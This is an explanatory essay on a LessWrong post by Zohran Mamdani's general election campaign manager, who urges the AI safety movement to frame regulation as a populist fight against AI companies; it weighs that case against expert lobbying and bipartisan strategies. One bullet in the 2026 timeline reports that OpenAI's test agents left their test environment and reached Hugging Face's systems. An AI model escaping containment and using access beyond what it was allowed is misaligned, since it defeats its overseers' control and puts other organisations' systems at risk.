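# A Mamdani campaign manager's advice to the AI safety movement on populism

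## The essay, its author and the people it addresses

On 14 November 2026, eleven days after the US midterm elections, the manager of Zohran Mamdani's general election campaign for mayor of New York published *I was Zohran’s campaign manager* on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the AI safety community writes. Writing as themayadecline, the author describes the effort to regulate AI as a fight against corporate power and urges people who want regulation to borrow the message and tactics of the populist left. The essay takes about five minutes to read.

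The AI safety movement consists of the researchers, advocates, donors and voters who want to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. Many of them worry most about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently ends human control over the future. Populism is a looser term. Here it means, as in Savage Minds' *AI Populism is Coming*, a politics that sets ordinary people against a remote elite and promises, in plain words, to do something about it. Left-wing populists identify that elite with concentrated wealth. Mamdani, a democratic socialist who campaigned on making New York affordable, is now among their best-known politicians.

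### The author

The author uses a username and gives no legal name, but describes their career in the post's opening lines. They spent a couple of years in data and technology at GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to people in poverty, then left to work on local, state and federal campaigns. They later worked on Mamdani's general election campaign, and in 2026 became a senior advisor to Guardrails Alliance, a political group that wants stricter rules for AI.

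The essay's author is almost certainly Maya Handa, judging by the campaign job and the "maya" in the username. *NYC Mayor's Race* (Stark-Miller, 2025) reported on 25 July 2025 that Mamdani, who had just won the Democratic primary, had hired Handa as campaign manager for the general election.

Handa managed Mamdani's general election campaign. Elle Bisgaard-Church managed the primary campaign, which Mamdani entered as an underdog, and became chief adviser when Handa arrived, CNN's Edward-Isaac Dovere reported. By then Mamdani was the Democratic nominee in a heavily Democratic city, and the campaign's job was to win over the rest of the party and begin planning an administration. Handa had spent the primary working for a rival, state senator Zellnor Myrie, who finished with 1% of the vote, according to amNY. This history doesn't disqualify the advice, but it matters because other people did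 most of the work behind the upset that made Mamdani famous.

Handa's background is firmly on the Democratic left. Newsmax's *Zohran Mamdani Names New Campaign Manager* (2025) lists Senator Elizabeth Warren and two former members of Congress, Jamaal Bowman and Mondaire Jones, as earlier employers. In January 2026 Mamdani, by then mayor, put Handa in charge of coordinating the city's preparations for the soccer World Cup. El Diario NY's *Zohran Mamdani nombra “zarina del Mundial” a su directora de campaña* (2026) describes the job as partly a means of pressing FIFA for cheaper tickets. The career summary on LessWrong omits this job, which came between the campaign and Guardrails Alliance.

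### LessWrong and its readers

LessWrong is the main forum of the rationalists, a community centered on the San Francisco Bay Area whose members try to reason from first principles and correct for their own biases. Eliezer Yudkowsky started the forum in 2009. He also founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organizations concerned with existential risk from AI. Readers vote on LessWrong posts, and a post's score is the weighted sum of its votes.

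The essay drew little attention by that measure. A stored copy of the page shows a score of 21, one comment and the label "Personal Blog", which the forum gives to posts that it does not promote to its front page. Other posts on political strategy from the same month drew no more discussion. *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026), a survey of grassroots groups, had a score of 52 and no comments. *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026), a short defense of partisan advocacy, had a score of 6 and no comments. These counts suggest that few of the forum's readers are interested in campaign strategy, but they are a poor guide to which argument readers preferred, because they were recorded at different points in each post's life.

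That lack of interest goes back to the people who built the AI safety field. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, they believed that a small group with enough brains, money and computing power could solve the problem without the public's help or permission. They also had a reason to keep quiet, because publicity might lead politicians and companies to see superhuman AI as a prize and start the race that the field wanted to prevent. Something like this did happen when *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller about the dangers of such systems, helped motivate the founding of OpenAI.

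Many in the movement also fear that if one party adopts AI safety as its cause, the other will turn against it, and that donors who fund partisan groups will no longer be welcome in the other party. garrison disputes this, arguing that a policy the public already likes does not become less popular when a partisan embraces it. The fact that garrison still felt the need to argue this two weeks after the Mamdani manager's essay suggests that the worry remains common.

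Funding has followed the same preferences. Gates, who founded the grassroots group Humans in Control, writes that such groups have received far less money than other parts of the AI safety field. Gates has an obvious stake in that judgment, but it fits the history. Still, the field's habits had begun to change before the essay appeared. MIRI helped pay for a month-long bootcamp in Berkeley, described in Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us*, where nearly 60 content creators had to post a video every day or leave the house. The organizers wanted to make existential risk a mainstream subject, but their rules did not cover whom to blame for it, which is the central question in a populist campaign.

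### Guardrails Alliance and the money on the other side

Guardrails Alliance, the author's current employer or client, is a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate its spending with candidates. Two Democratic operatives, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, launched it on 18 June 2026. It then had about $5 million and hoped to reach $15 million by the end of the election cycle, according to Constantin's *Guardrails Alliance* (2026).

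Much of the early support came from organized labor and the established left. *Tech Industry Defector in NY-12 Gets Boost From New Super PAC* (Wimbish, 2026) lists the American Federation of Teachers, the American Association of University Professors, the Working Families Party, Movement Voter Project and UltraViolet Action, as well as individual donors, including current and former tech workers. A sister nonprofit, Guardrails Action, started at the same time to lobby against the AI industry.

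Two much richer networks were already spending on the same elections:

- **Leading the Future** launched in August 2025 with the backing of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon*, described it as a push against tougher AI laws and the lawmakers behind them. It supports candidates in both parties and had raised more than $140 million by October 2026, according to Curi (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*.
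- **Public First Action** supports candidates who want more government oversight of AI, and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* puts its funds at $80 million, half of it from the AI company Anthropic. In July 2026 it announced a $15 million project to win Republicans and conservatives over to AI safeguards, as Baeza Garcia (2026), in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*, reported.

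Guardrails could not match either network's spending, so its founders focused their message on the industry's spending. Its first advertisements, a $250,000 pair of videos, supported Alex Bores, a New York state assemblymember who had written a state AI safety law, in a congressional primary that he lost. The videos said more about the millions that AI billionaires were spending to stop him than about the law. Adam Green, a founding board member of Guardrails Action, compared the method to "the torpedo blowing up the Death Star", Wimbish reported.

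This approach makes Guardrails the leading example of the AI populists, groups that see the main problem with AI as who controls it and try to turn the industry's political money into a liability. The Guardrails Alliance website lists publishing the industry's donor networks first among its tasks, ahead of supporting candidates and building a grassroots coalition. The group also insists that it is not against technology. It says its coalition includes AI safety researchers, union members, parents and veterans of older fights over corporate power and civil rights. The essay's author was therefore writing to people whom Guardrails already listed as members.

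In October the group entered the general election, announcing $1.2 million of digital and streaming advertisements against three candidates whom Leading the Future had backed: Republicans Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona, and Democratic Representative Jimmy Gomez of California, whose opponent was a democratic socialist. That was less than 1% of what Leading the Future had raised. On the same day Guardrails Action released a letter threatening "active, mobilized opposition" to candidates who would not commit to safety regulations, according to Gold (2026), in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*.

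Guardrails had some grounds for thinking the pressure worked. At the end of September, Brockman told OpenAI staff in an internal message that Leading the Future had become a distraction for people at the company. He and his wife had given Leading the Future $25 million and had no plans to give more, according to the text quoted in Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*. Curi instead reports that a $25 million donation was withdrawn, and links this to pressure from tech workers, whom Guardrails had helped to rally. The accounts differ on whether money was returned, but in both a major donor pulled back because of what employees thought rather than because of lost votes.

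Guardrails Action polled more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio with the progressive firm Data for Progress. About three-quarters, including about three in five Republicans, said they would be less likely to support a candidate who took money from AI super PACs, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic*. But Guardrails Action had an interest in the result, and people who dislike a donor when a pollster names it may not think of that donor when they vote.

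### How AI became an election issue in 2026

Dislike of AI was widespread well before the summer. In an NBC News poll in March, cited by Savage Minds, 57% of registered voters said the risks of AI outweighed its benefits and 34% said the opposite. But the issue lacked salience, which is how much an issue matters to voters compared with other issues. A person can want AI slowed down and still choose a candidate based on rents or immigration. 80,000 Hours, a group that helps people choose careers with a large social effect, says in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that large majorities in the US, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue is not yet extremely important to them.

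Events from July onward narrowed the gap:

- **July:** AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.
- **After the incident:** Employees of frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, issued an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Jacob Coxon's resignation drew still wider attention when a post about it spread across social media.
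- **September:** Senators received a letter calling for binding federal rules, and leading Democrats began to compete over who took the danger most seriously.
- **3 November:** Voters went to the polls in the midterm elections.

In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, describes political attention as having kept accelerating after the Hugging Face incident, with Coxon's resignation as the tipping point. He has warned about AI risk for years, so he may be inclined to see a turning point. The polling he quotes only partly supports him. David Shor, a Democratic pollster, found that the salience of AI had risen as much in a single week as in the whole previous year, but it still ranked 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime.

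Politicians moved faster than one would expect from the ranking. Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, had arranged to meet one representative in Washington, but about six came through the room and asked how much time was left and what they should do. On 16 September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), joined organizations as different as Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies in a letter to the Senate. They cited the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts, and asked for safety standards that the government would set and enforce.

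President Trump called the warnings a "HOAX". Democrats considering a run for president took the opposite view, according to Boston 25 News' *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals*. Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered officials to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies, and Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia called for inspectors in the labs and an international treaty. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI had themselves asked for more government oversight by then, which makes it harder to describe the dispute as one between the companies and the public.

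After the midterms, Guardrails Alliance sent every Democratic office in the House and Senate a memorandum, based on focus groups and polling, advising them to make AI and data centers a central part of their message in the new Congress. Thomas explained the reasoning in an interview with Holzman in *How to Channel Voters’ Anxieties About Data Centers*. Unlike those offices, which already knew how to run against an industry, most LessWrong readers had never tried.

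## The essay's argument that AI safety is a fight against corporate power

themayadecline starts with the companies that build AI systems and likens them to the corporations that labor and the populist left have fought throughout history. Much of the AI safety field instead treats its problem as a technical one, because nobody yet knows how to ensure that an AI system far more capable than humans reliably does what people want.

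In the essay's opening argument, the author sets out who the opponents are and what they want. It comes to six premises:

1. Any regulation that meaningfully lowers existential risk, such as a pause on frontier models or a ban on superintelligence, will also meaningfully cut the labs' profits.
2. The labs put profit first, and Anthropic does so no less than OpenAI now that it has sold shares to the public.
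3. Neither lab will therefore be an ally when substantial limits on its power are under discussion.
4. The struggle will last for decades as the technology advances, and one bill will not end it.
5. Laws on other harms, such as denied health benefits, lost jobs and chatbots in schools, also cut profits. They belong to the same struggle because those harms weaken society's resilience to catastrophe.
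6. Labor and the populist left know how to win such fights, with a message and tactics that are effective and popular.

The author wants readers to stop relying on the labs and to start campaigning as the populist left does. A person could accept either piece of advice without the other. Someone who expects the companies to fight a pause might still prefer to beat them through quiet lobbying, and someone who trusts Anthropic completely might still think only a mass movement can get a law passed.

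### What regulation would cost the labs

The claim about profits is an economic forecast, and it is hard to dispute for a pause or a ban on superintelligence. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and its share sale in November valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). That is about 46 times its annual revenue at that pace. Investors who pay that much are betting on much better models than Anthropic sells today, and a pause would forbid those models. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies lined up to buy a further $26 billion of shares. They would lose money both as investors and as sellers of the chips or computing power that AI development requires.

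Some companies already warn investors that New York's RAISE Act, a much milder safety law written by Alex Bores, could hurt their business. The American Prospect gives Elon Musk's SpaceX as an example. These warnings are weak evidence on their own, since lawyers include almost anything that might go wrong.

But the author's claim covers *any* regulation that meaningfully reduces existential risk, and that is much harder to defend. Some measures might lower the risk at a modest cost, such as requiring labs to guard their models against theft or let outside inspectors test them before release. A general pause might even raise profits for a while, because the labs could keep selling their existing models without paying to train new ones. Limiting a company's power also doesn't always make its owners poorer. After the Supreme Court ordered the breakup of Standard Oil in 1911, shares in the successor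 companies rose and John D. Rockefeller grew richer. The author could reply that a measure the labs can tolerate isn't meaningful, but then the premise is true by definition and can't be used to predict what the labs will do.

Some on the left think that fear of AI helps the labs' business. Merchant (2026) argued in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out* that this narrative is leaving Anthropic and OpenAI "poised for maximal profit". Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees with people who call such warnings marketing. He points out that the labs, especially Anthropic, discourage current employees from discussing existential risk in public, mostly through cultural pressure, which would make little sense if the labs wanted to spread the story. Both writers could be partly right, since talk of all-powerful machines may raise a company's value while a ban on building them would destroy much of it. Merchant's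 objection is therefore a reason to worry about the movement's message, but it does little to weaken the forecast.

The rest of the argument depends on some version of that forecast. If the labs had nothing to lose from a pause, they would have little reason to resist one, and its supporters would not need to learn how to fight an industry.

### Whether the labs' motives matter

The claim that the labs put profit first is about their leaders' motives. The author thinks Anthropic's reputation as the responsible company may be only branding. They note that OpenAI once promised to be responsible too, and argue that the bill Anthropic circulated earlier in 2026 was too weak for a company that cared most about humanity's future. They also write that Anthropic had already gone public, but its shares did not begin trading until 19 November, five days after the essay appeared.

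That slip matters little, because the pressure from investors began before the listing. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 because they worried about its approach to safety, and they quickly raised hundreds of millions of dollars, WGCU reports. The listing adds a daily share price and many more owners. The author's claim holds only if this pressure outweighs the leaders' other concerns whenever they conflict. That may be true, but having shareholders does not prove it, and Anthropic's conduct is better evidence than its stock listing.

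The prediction that neither lab will be an ally applies only when "substantial checks on their power are on the table", so it doesn't rule out cooperation on smaller measures. It could be wrong even if both labs care mainly about money. A lab that would never slow down alone might accept a rule that slowed its rivals too, because it would no longer lose customers to them. A lab that was ahead might even welcome a rule that kept the others behind.

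Campaigners need a plan that still works if the labs withdraw their support, whether or not Anthropic is sincere. Even a sincere company can change its leaders, run short of money or lose its market to a less careful competitor. The essay's practical advice about the labs therefore depends only on the claim that their help is unreliable.

### A longer fight over more harms

The left's history supports the prediction of a decades-long struggle. The Nation (2026) compared the revolt against data centers to the 19th-century Populists' campaign against the railroad and oil industries, and singled out the reformer Henry Demarest Lloyd. Lloyd published his attack on Standard Oil in 1881. Congress passed its first antitrust law in 1890, and Standard Oil was broken up in 1911.

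That timetable will alarm many LessWrong readers, who expect AI to surpass people at most tasks within years. If they are right, a movement that takes 30 years to win will win far too late. The author proposes passing baseline regulation first and fighting on afterwards. This requires a movement that can both win quickly and last, and a group that is good at one may be poor at the other. The case for populist methods, unlike the case against relying on the labs, depends on how long the struggle lasts, because a permanent organization is worth building only if there will be more than one battle.

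The author makes an economic claim and a claim about resilience when discussing other harms, and both have weak points. A law against using AI to deny people health benefits would first affect insurers and government agencies, and would cut the labs' income only if those customers then bought less AI. The resilience claim is plausible for mass unemployment, which could leave a country less able to cope with a disaster. It is less clear how chatbots in schools would affect a country's chances of surviving a loss of control over AI, unless the worry is that a generation will be unable to think without them.

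*We are fighting a shared battle*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a simpler, political case for combining the issues. It argues that the same few companies are the source of whichever danger people worry about, so people with different worries should oppose them together. This argument makes no claim about resilience. But people who oppose the same companies may still want different outcomes.

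A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in the spring of 2026 shows the difficulty. It would have banned new data centers until Congress passed laws to make AI safe, share its economic gains and keep it from raising electricity bills. The Transformer article *AI populism's safety problem* criticized the bill for not defining "safe" and not including a route to an international treaty. Sanders spoke at length about extinction when he announced the bill. Ocasio-Cortez also used the word "existential," but she was describing immigration enforcement, deepfakes and electricity costs.

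Transformer calls people worried about extinction "a very junior partner" in this coalition. The policy analyst Anton Leicht explains that environmental and labor groups have larger lobbies and more members, so they will usually prevail when the partners have to choose. Trust is also low. Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Sanders, has accused established AI safety groups of "coziness around AI development". The essay's premise helps the movement only if the larger partners still want limits on frontier models after they have won something on jobs or electricity, and shared hostility to the companies doesn't guarantee that they will.

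### How the populist left expects to win

The claim that the left knows how to win requires that its methods worked against earlier industries and will work against the AI industry. It also requires that the left want to use them. As late as February 2026, *The left is missing out on AI* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) found that the left had mostly chosen to hate, mock or ignore AI and had left the debate about its long-term effects to the right. That was changing by the summer. On 10 August, more than 30 students protested at OpenAI's new lobbying headquarters in Washington, and police arrested 13 of them, according to *Building Power, One Person at a Time* (Wimbish, 2026).

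The author wants the movement to raise the salience of its message, then build political power, and finally pass "transformational legislation". Writing by and about the left's organizers explains how each step could lead to the next. Campaigners begin by naming an opponent, because voters can follow a conflict more easily than a policy. The socialist magazine Jacobin, using Sanders as its main example, credits economic populism with "a clear moral story of conflict" between ordinary people and those who exploit them, and contrasts this with moderates' abstract appeals to unity or democracy. "AI safety" is at least as abstract as "democracy", and a campaign against billionaires who are gambling with other people's lives would be much easier to explain on a doorstep.

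Treating AI safety as a fight against corporate power would also leave out part of the problem. The author wants to "put the American people in control of AI", but many people who fear existential risk doubt that anyone could control a superhuman system. A publicly owned laboratory could lose control of one just as a private company could. Governments also have their own reasons to race. In September President Trump told the United Nations that the United States rejected any global scheme to control AI and that whoever wins AI wins, according to a post that Merchant quotes. Populists can plausibly answer that corporate money helps keep governments in the race, but the companies would still be only one of several causes of the danger.

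Other critics of the industry avoid the difficulty by leaving extinction out of their argument. *A roadmap for action*, by the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, also calls the dispute "a fight about power, not progress". But it groups predictions of doom with visions of utopia, because both encourage people to treat the technology as something that simply happens to them. The LessWrong essay attempts the harder task of keeping the extinction risk and still blaming the companies for it.

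Naming an opponent should make AI safety more salient, and salience turns public agreement into political pressure. garrison argues that partisan criticism moves even Trump when the public already agrees with the critics, citing his retreats on tariffs and on the federal operation in Minneapolis. Two cases are limited evidence, and tariffs also raise prices and unsettle investors, which gave Trump other reasons to back down. With AI, pressure from investors would work against the critics. garrison concedes that it will be exceedingly difficult to get Trump to do something he thinks would hurt the stock market.

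Attention fades unless somebody organizes the people who are interested. Writers on the left distinguish mobilizing, which means getting many people to do something once, from organizing, which means building long relationships that develop members' skills and give them real power in a group. The Forge, a publication for organizers, argues that groups need both. A permanent core of skilled volunteers is the best way to reach large numbers of people. Organizers told Wimbish that without such a core, volunteers who are only asked to knock on more doors burn out and leave.

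The labor historian Nelson Lichtenstein explained to Wimbish why unions are so good at getting their members to vote for a candidate. A union is always fighting about something, whether wages or a grievance on the shop floor, so its members come to know and trust one another. When one of them suggests voting for a candidate, the others don't need much persuading. This is a problem for the AI safety movement, because people who fear extinction have no similar everyday disputes in which to win small victories together.

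Everyday harms could fill that gap, which is a better reason to include them than the argument about resilience. The Nation traces the data center revolt partly to fears of water rationing and higher electricity bills, which give neighbors a common cause. But the people who join such fights may not go on to campaign against superintelligence.

The last step is to make it damaging for politicians to take the other side. Guardrails Alliance hopes to do this by turning the industry's money into a liability. Common Dreams reported that about 85% of likely voters in Guardrails Action's three-state poll were concerned about AI companies and executives spending to influence the midterms. About 72% were concerned about money from AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobbying group. Shaunna Thomas of Guardrails Action said the AI industry had made itself as toxic in months as AIPAC and the National Rifle Association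 had in years.

The industry also relies on candidates' fear of losing. Common Dreams' _'F*ck the Consultants'_ describes a Politico report that advisers were privately telling Democrats in close races in September to avoid AI regulation because tech groups might spend heavily against them. Each side is trying to persuade the same nervous candidates that the other is safer to offend. The industry has an advantage because candidates can anticipate attack ads but can only guess how many voters care where the money came from. To change how candidates weigh these risks, the populists need some well-known defeats that politicians blame on AI money.

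Democracy Uprising summarizes the work of Stephanie Luce and Deepak Bhargava, sympathetic students of organizing who describe seven models that they think movements should combine, including base-building, disruption, shifting the public narrative and electoral work. They complain of a "cultish tendency" to exalt one approach and denigrate the rest. Their criticism applies both to an AI safety movement that trusts only experts and to a populist who would replace the experts with organizers.

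### What the farm workers won

Mamdani's campaign drew on this tradition in 2025 when it consulted Marshall Ganz, who teaches organizing at Harvard and was the main architect of Barack Obama's 2008 volunteer movement. Ganz's career began with the civil rights campaign in Mississippi in 1964 and the United Farm Workers' grape strike of 1965 to 1970, according to Waging Nonviolence's *Marshall Ganz sees path to power under Trump* (2025). The strike, one of the American left's most admired campaigns, closely followed the theory.

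In September 1965, Filipino grape workers led by Larry Itliong went on strike over pay around Delano, California. About a week later, the National Farm Workers Association joined them. Cesar Chavez and Dolores Huerta had founded this mostly Mexican American group three years earlier, so it already had an organized base when the strike began. The two groups merged in 1966 and later became the United Farm Workers.

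The strikers could not win by striking alone. Federal labor law excluded farm workers, so growers had no duty to bargain with them and could bring in replacements. The union therefore sent strikers and volunteers, many with no experience of politics, to cities across the country to ask people to stop buying grapes. The boycott turned a local wage dispute into a national cause and reduced the growers' sales.

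Schenley Industries, a liquor company with vineyards near Delano, signed a contract in 1966. Most of the area's large grape growers held out until July 1970, almost five years after the walkout. The contracts they then signed covered about 10,000 workers, raised their pay, funded a health plan and restricted the use of dangerous pesticides. The pesticide rules protected workers and also appealed to shoppers who worried about what was on their food. The LessWrong author hopes to link the interests of people worried about extinction and people worried about everyday harms in a similar way.

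Much of this victory lasted only three years. When the contracts ran out in 1973, most growers signed with a rival union, the Teamsters, and the United Farm Workers lost most of its members. In 1975 California, under its new governor, Jerry Brown, gave farm workers a lasting legal right to choose a union by secret ballot. The campaign had taken five years to win contracts and ten to win a state law, and federal labor law still excludes farm workers. This history supports the author's warning that one victory does not end a struggle, but it is less encouraging for anyone who needs a federal AI law soon.

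The strike also shows why the left's methods could work even if the author is too hard on Anthropic. The union gained by treating growers differently, and its approach didn't require them all to be equally greedy. It ended its boycott of Schenley when the company signed. In 1970 it let growers who settled early sell grapes under the union label, to give shoppers something to buy and the holdouts a reason to settle. An AI campaign like this would reward the first lab to accept real limits and use its example to press the others. That will be harder for campaigners who have already told the public that all the labs are the same.

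Employees could apply the same pressure from inside. *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, a blog many rationalists read, argues that a company would want to negotiate if a dozen of its best AI researchers threatened to leave, because people with their skills are so scarce. It argues that even staff who think their company already puts safety first should organize, because this would give the company more options. Deals between unions attract less antitrust scrutiny than deals between companies, so workers at rival labs could agree to slow down when their executives could not.

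Lab employees who could strike are the closest equivalent in AI to the farm workers, and their position is stronger in one respect, because they are harder to replace than pickers, whom growers could replace within days. But the pickers had little to lose, while many lab employees own shares in the company they would be striking against, and a pause would lower the value of everyone's shares, including theirs.

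## The case for expert influence and support from both parties

Many people who fear advanced AI think a left-populist campaign would make AI harder to regulate. Some want no mass movement and would rather rely on experts who already have politicians' attention. Others want a public campaign that conservatives can join without feeling they have changed sides.

### What experts won and lost

The older approach is the inside game, seeking influence through expert advice, lobbying and jobs in government or companies, without mass mobilization. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, a late 2025 article, credits it with real results. President Biden signed an executive order in October 2023 that made AI developers more open about their most powerful models. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute, which hired researchers from leading labs to test models, and other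 countries followed. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024 with rules that safety advocates inside regulatory bodies had pushed for, covering transparency and red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a model misbehave.

Much of this did not last. Trump canceled Biden's order after returning to office in January 2025, and by the end of that year the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its law. But since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers, The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. The British institute also remained after the government that founded it left office.

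These reversals are the populists' best evidence against relying on experts. Few voters had asked for Biden's order, so Trump lost little by canceling it, while the industry had plenty of money for politicians who didn't regulate it. A candidate for Congress in rural Virginia made a similar argument in The New Republic's *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta*. The candidate thinks neither party has offered a serious national strategy on AI, and sees the industry's political money as the most obvious explanation. The candidate had planned to focus on the cost of living for the first few months of the campaign, but voters asked about AI at every event in the first week. If those voters are typical, the public is ready to defend AI rules, but the experts have never asked it to.

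That explains why the order was fragile, but a populist campaign might not have saved it. Democrats lost the 2024 election mostly over other issues, and a movement allied with them would have lost too. Any president can cancel a predecessor's order, however popular it is. The EU's rules have been harder to undo partly because they are law, and experts have not yet persuaded Congress to pass a comparable one.

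### Why Leicht opposes a mass movement

Leicht makes the fullest argument against mass mobilization in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025, two weeks before Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out. He was arguing with MIRI and with PauseAI, a protest group that wants to halt development of the most powerful systems, and had no reason to think about Mamdani. He isn't against slowing AI down, and argued in a 2026 interview with ChinaTalk that a coordinated slowdown might work, though a pause wouldn't.

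Leicht thinks most supporters of AI regulation worry about jobs, inequality, the environment or the power of tech companies, and don't share the AI safety movement's fears about losing control of AI. A mass movement would have to recruit these people, so its message would have to be simple and broad enough to include their concerns.

Useful AI policy, on the other hand, is detailed and keeps changing. Suppose a movement had formed to demand a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, or special rules for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Leicht says such demands had become unworkable by 2025. Chinese models were more competitive, and developers were getting better results by using more computing power when a model answers a question, which a limit on training doesn't cover. A few experts can drop an outdated demand quickly, but people who have marched for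 it may see the change as a betrayal, and the movement may split.

Leicht's example of a successful movement is the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union. It united people behind a single demand even though they disliked the EU for very different reasons, but Leicht doubts that anyone could have moved them on to another cause. He points to the weak results of UKIP, the main anti-EU party, in the years after the 2016 referendum. AI safety experts agree on no demand that large. The measures they do agree on, such as protection for whistleblowers, are too modest to get people to protest.

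A reader replied in the comments that Brexit shows the opposite. Less than a decade after the referendum, much of the same coalition had regrouped under the same leader over migration and control, and was saying that elites had thwarted Brexit. The reader argued that populist movements often gain from changing their demands, because each disappointment gives them a new grievance against the elite. A campaign to pause AI could grow in the same way.

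The reader admitted that this rarely produces good policy, which is a serious problem for people worried about extinction. A party can succeed by continuing to win votes on new issues, but a movement meant to prevent a catastrophe has failed if it ends up demanding the wrong law, even if it keeps growing.

A better answer to Leicht is to keep the goal fixed and let experts work out the details. A goal like "Don't build AI that nobody can control" will not go out of date when training methods change. PauseAI US already works somewhat like this. Its organizing director, Felix de Simone, told Transformer that the group welcomes people with any worry about AI if they agree with its proposed solutions.

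Leicht anticipates this answer and thinks politicians would exploit it. Politicians support a policy because they expect its backers to reward them at the next election. If the backers want only "AI safety", a politician can satisfy them with a law that sounds tough but does little about the worst risks. Whether Leicht is right depends on whether the movement's members would trust experts who called a popular bill worthless. Unions have usually spent years earning that trust, which a new movement would not yet have.

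This is harder because nobody can see whether the risk of extinction is falling. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see from the number of deaths whether a policy was working. Some apparent victories in AI safety might even make things worse, for instance if labs stopped releasing their best models and used them only internally, where outsiders could not examine them.

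Leicht expects such a movement to drift toward causes that are easier to explain and win. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, told Transformer that people who poorly understand the problem would overwhelm an alliance with broader anti-AI groups, citing the dispute over data centers' water use. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill on data centers is close to what Leicht feared.

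Leicht also thinks a movement could damage support AI safety already has. In the summer of 2025, 99 senators voted to strip a ban on state AI laws from a larger bill. He credits public opposition, which Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had voiced in Washington. Senators took it seriously because it looked spontaneous. If a few wealthy AI safety donors had organized the phone calls, supporters of the ban could have dismissed them as astroturf, meaning a paid campaign made to look like the work of ordinary people.

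The vote can also support the other side, because it was one of the movement's few political victories that year and, by Leicht's own account, it came from popular anger. De Simone and the Mamdani campaign manager could reasonably ask why the movement should wait for such anger to appear by itself. Leicht addressed this in a reply to another reader, saying that he does not object to people getting involved, only to building and incubating a movement strategically.

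This makes his disagreement with the populists narrower than his title suggests. By the fall of 2026, unions, parents and people living near data centers were already organizing for their own reasons. Because Guardrails Alliance has union backing, it is less open to the charge of astroturfing than a group that a few donors created, but it is just as vulnerable to drift.

Leicht also worries that the public will judge careful researchers by the movement's wildest members. In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a reported threat from an activist said to be a senior member of Stop AI. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence. Research on what sociologists call the radical flank suggests that extreme groups can help moderates, but only when people can tell the two apart. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, cites Insulate Britain, whose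 members blocked major roads. The public disliked the tactic, but home insulation got far more attention and moderate groups won changes in policy. Leicht doubts that AI safety could benefit similarly, because the same donors would probably fund both the protesters and the experts.

He would rather see many small groups that each speak for one set of people. His model is Encode, a youth advocacy organization that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. Artists could organize around copyright, and workers around their jobs. Such groups would be harder to take over, and a scandal in one would do less harm to the others. They would also draw attention to everyday harms in AI politics, as the Mamdani campaign manager wants, without asking everyone to join the same movement.

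### New money and a broad alliance

Leicht wrote his later essay, *The Flood*, in 2026, before Anthropic's listing. In it, he expects many of the lab employees whose shares have made them rich to spend part of their money on AI policy. He hopes this will help presidential candidates find serious things to say about safety before the 2028 primaries pull both parties toward "vulgar populism". But he also fears that too much money will go through too few organizations. Conspicuous spending by the industry's critics could scare candidates off the subject, as the industry's own spending has.

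His main example is the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages from Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. It would have turned the strongest state laws on frontier AI into federal law and given more money to the government's AI testing center. In return, the industry would have gotten preemption, meaning the federal law would have overridden many state laws on AI development.

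Leading AI safety groups rejected the deal. ARI, which has ties to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan that hardly mentioned the bill's safety rules. One showed a candlelight vigil for dead children as it urged viewers to oppose preemption.

Leicht sees two reasons for this response. The groups believed a later bill would be better because AI was becoming more important to voters. They had also joined a very broad alliance to defeat the ban on state laws, and the child safety groups, unions and right-wing populists in it would never have accepted preemption in exchange for rules on frontier models. The alliance was good at stopping bills, but its members agreed on much less about what to support.

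This finding counts against the hope that support from both parties will avoid the problems of populism. A coalition from Bannon to the unions may be even harder to steer than one on the left, because its members share fewer aims.

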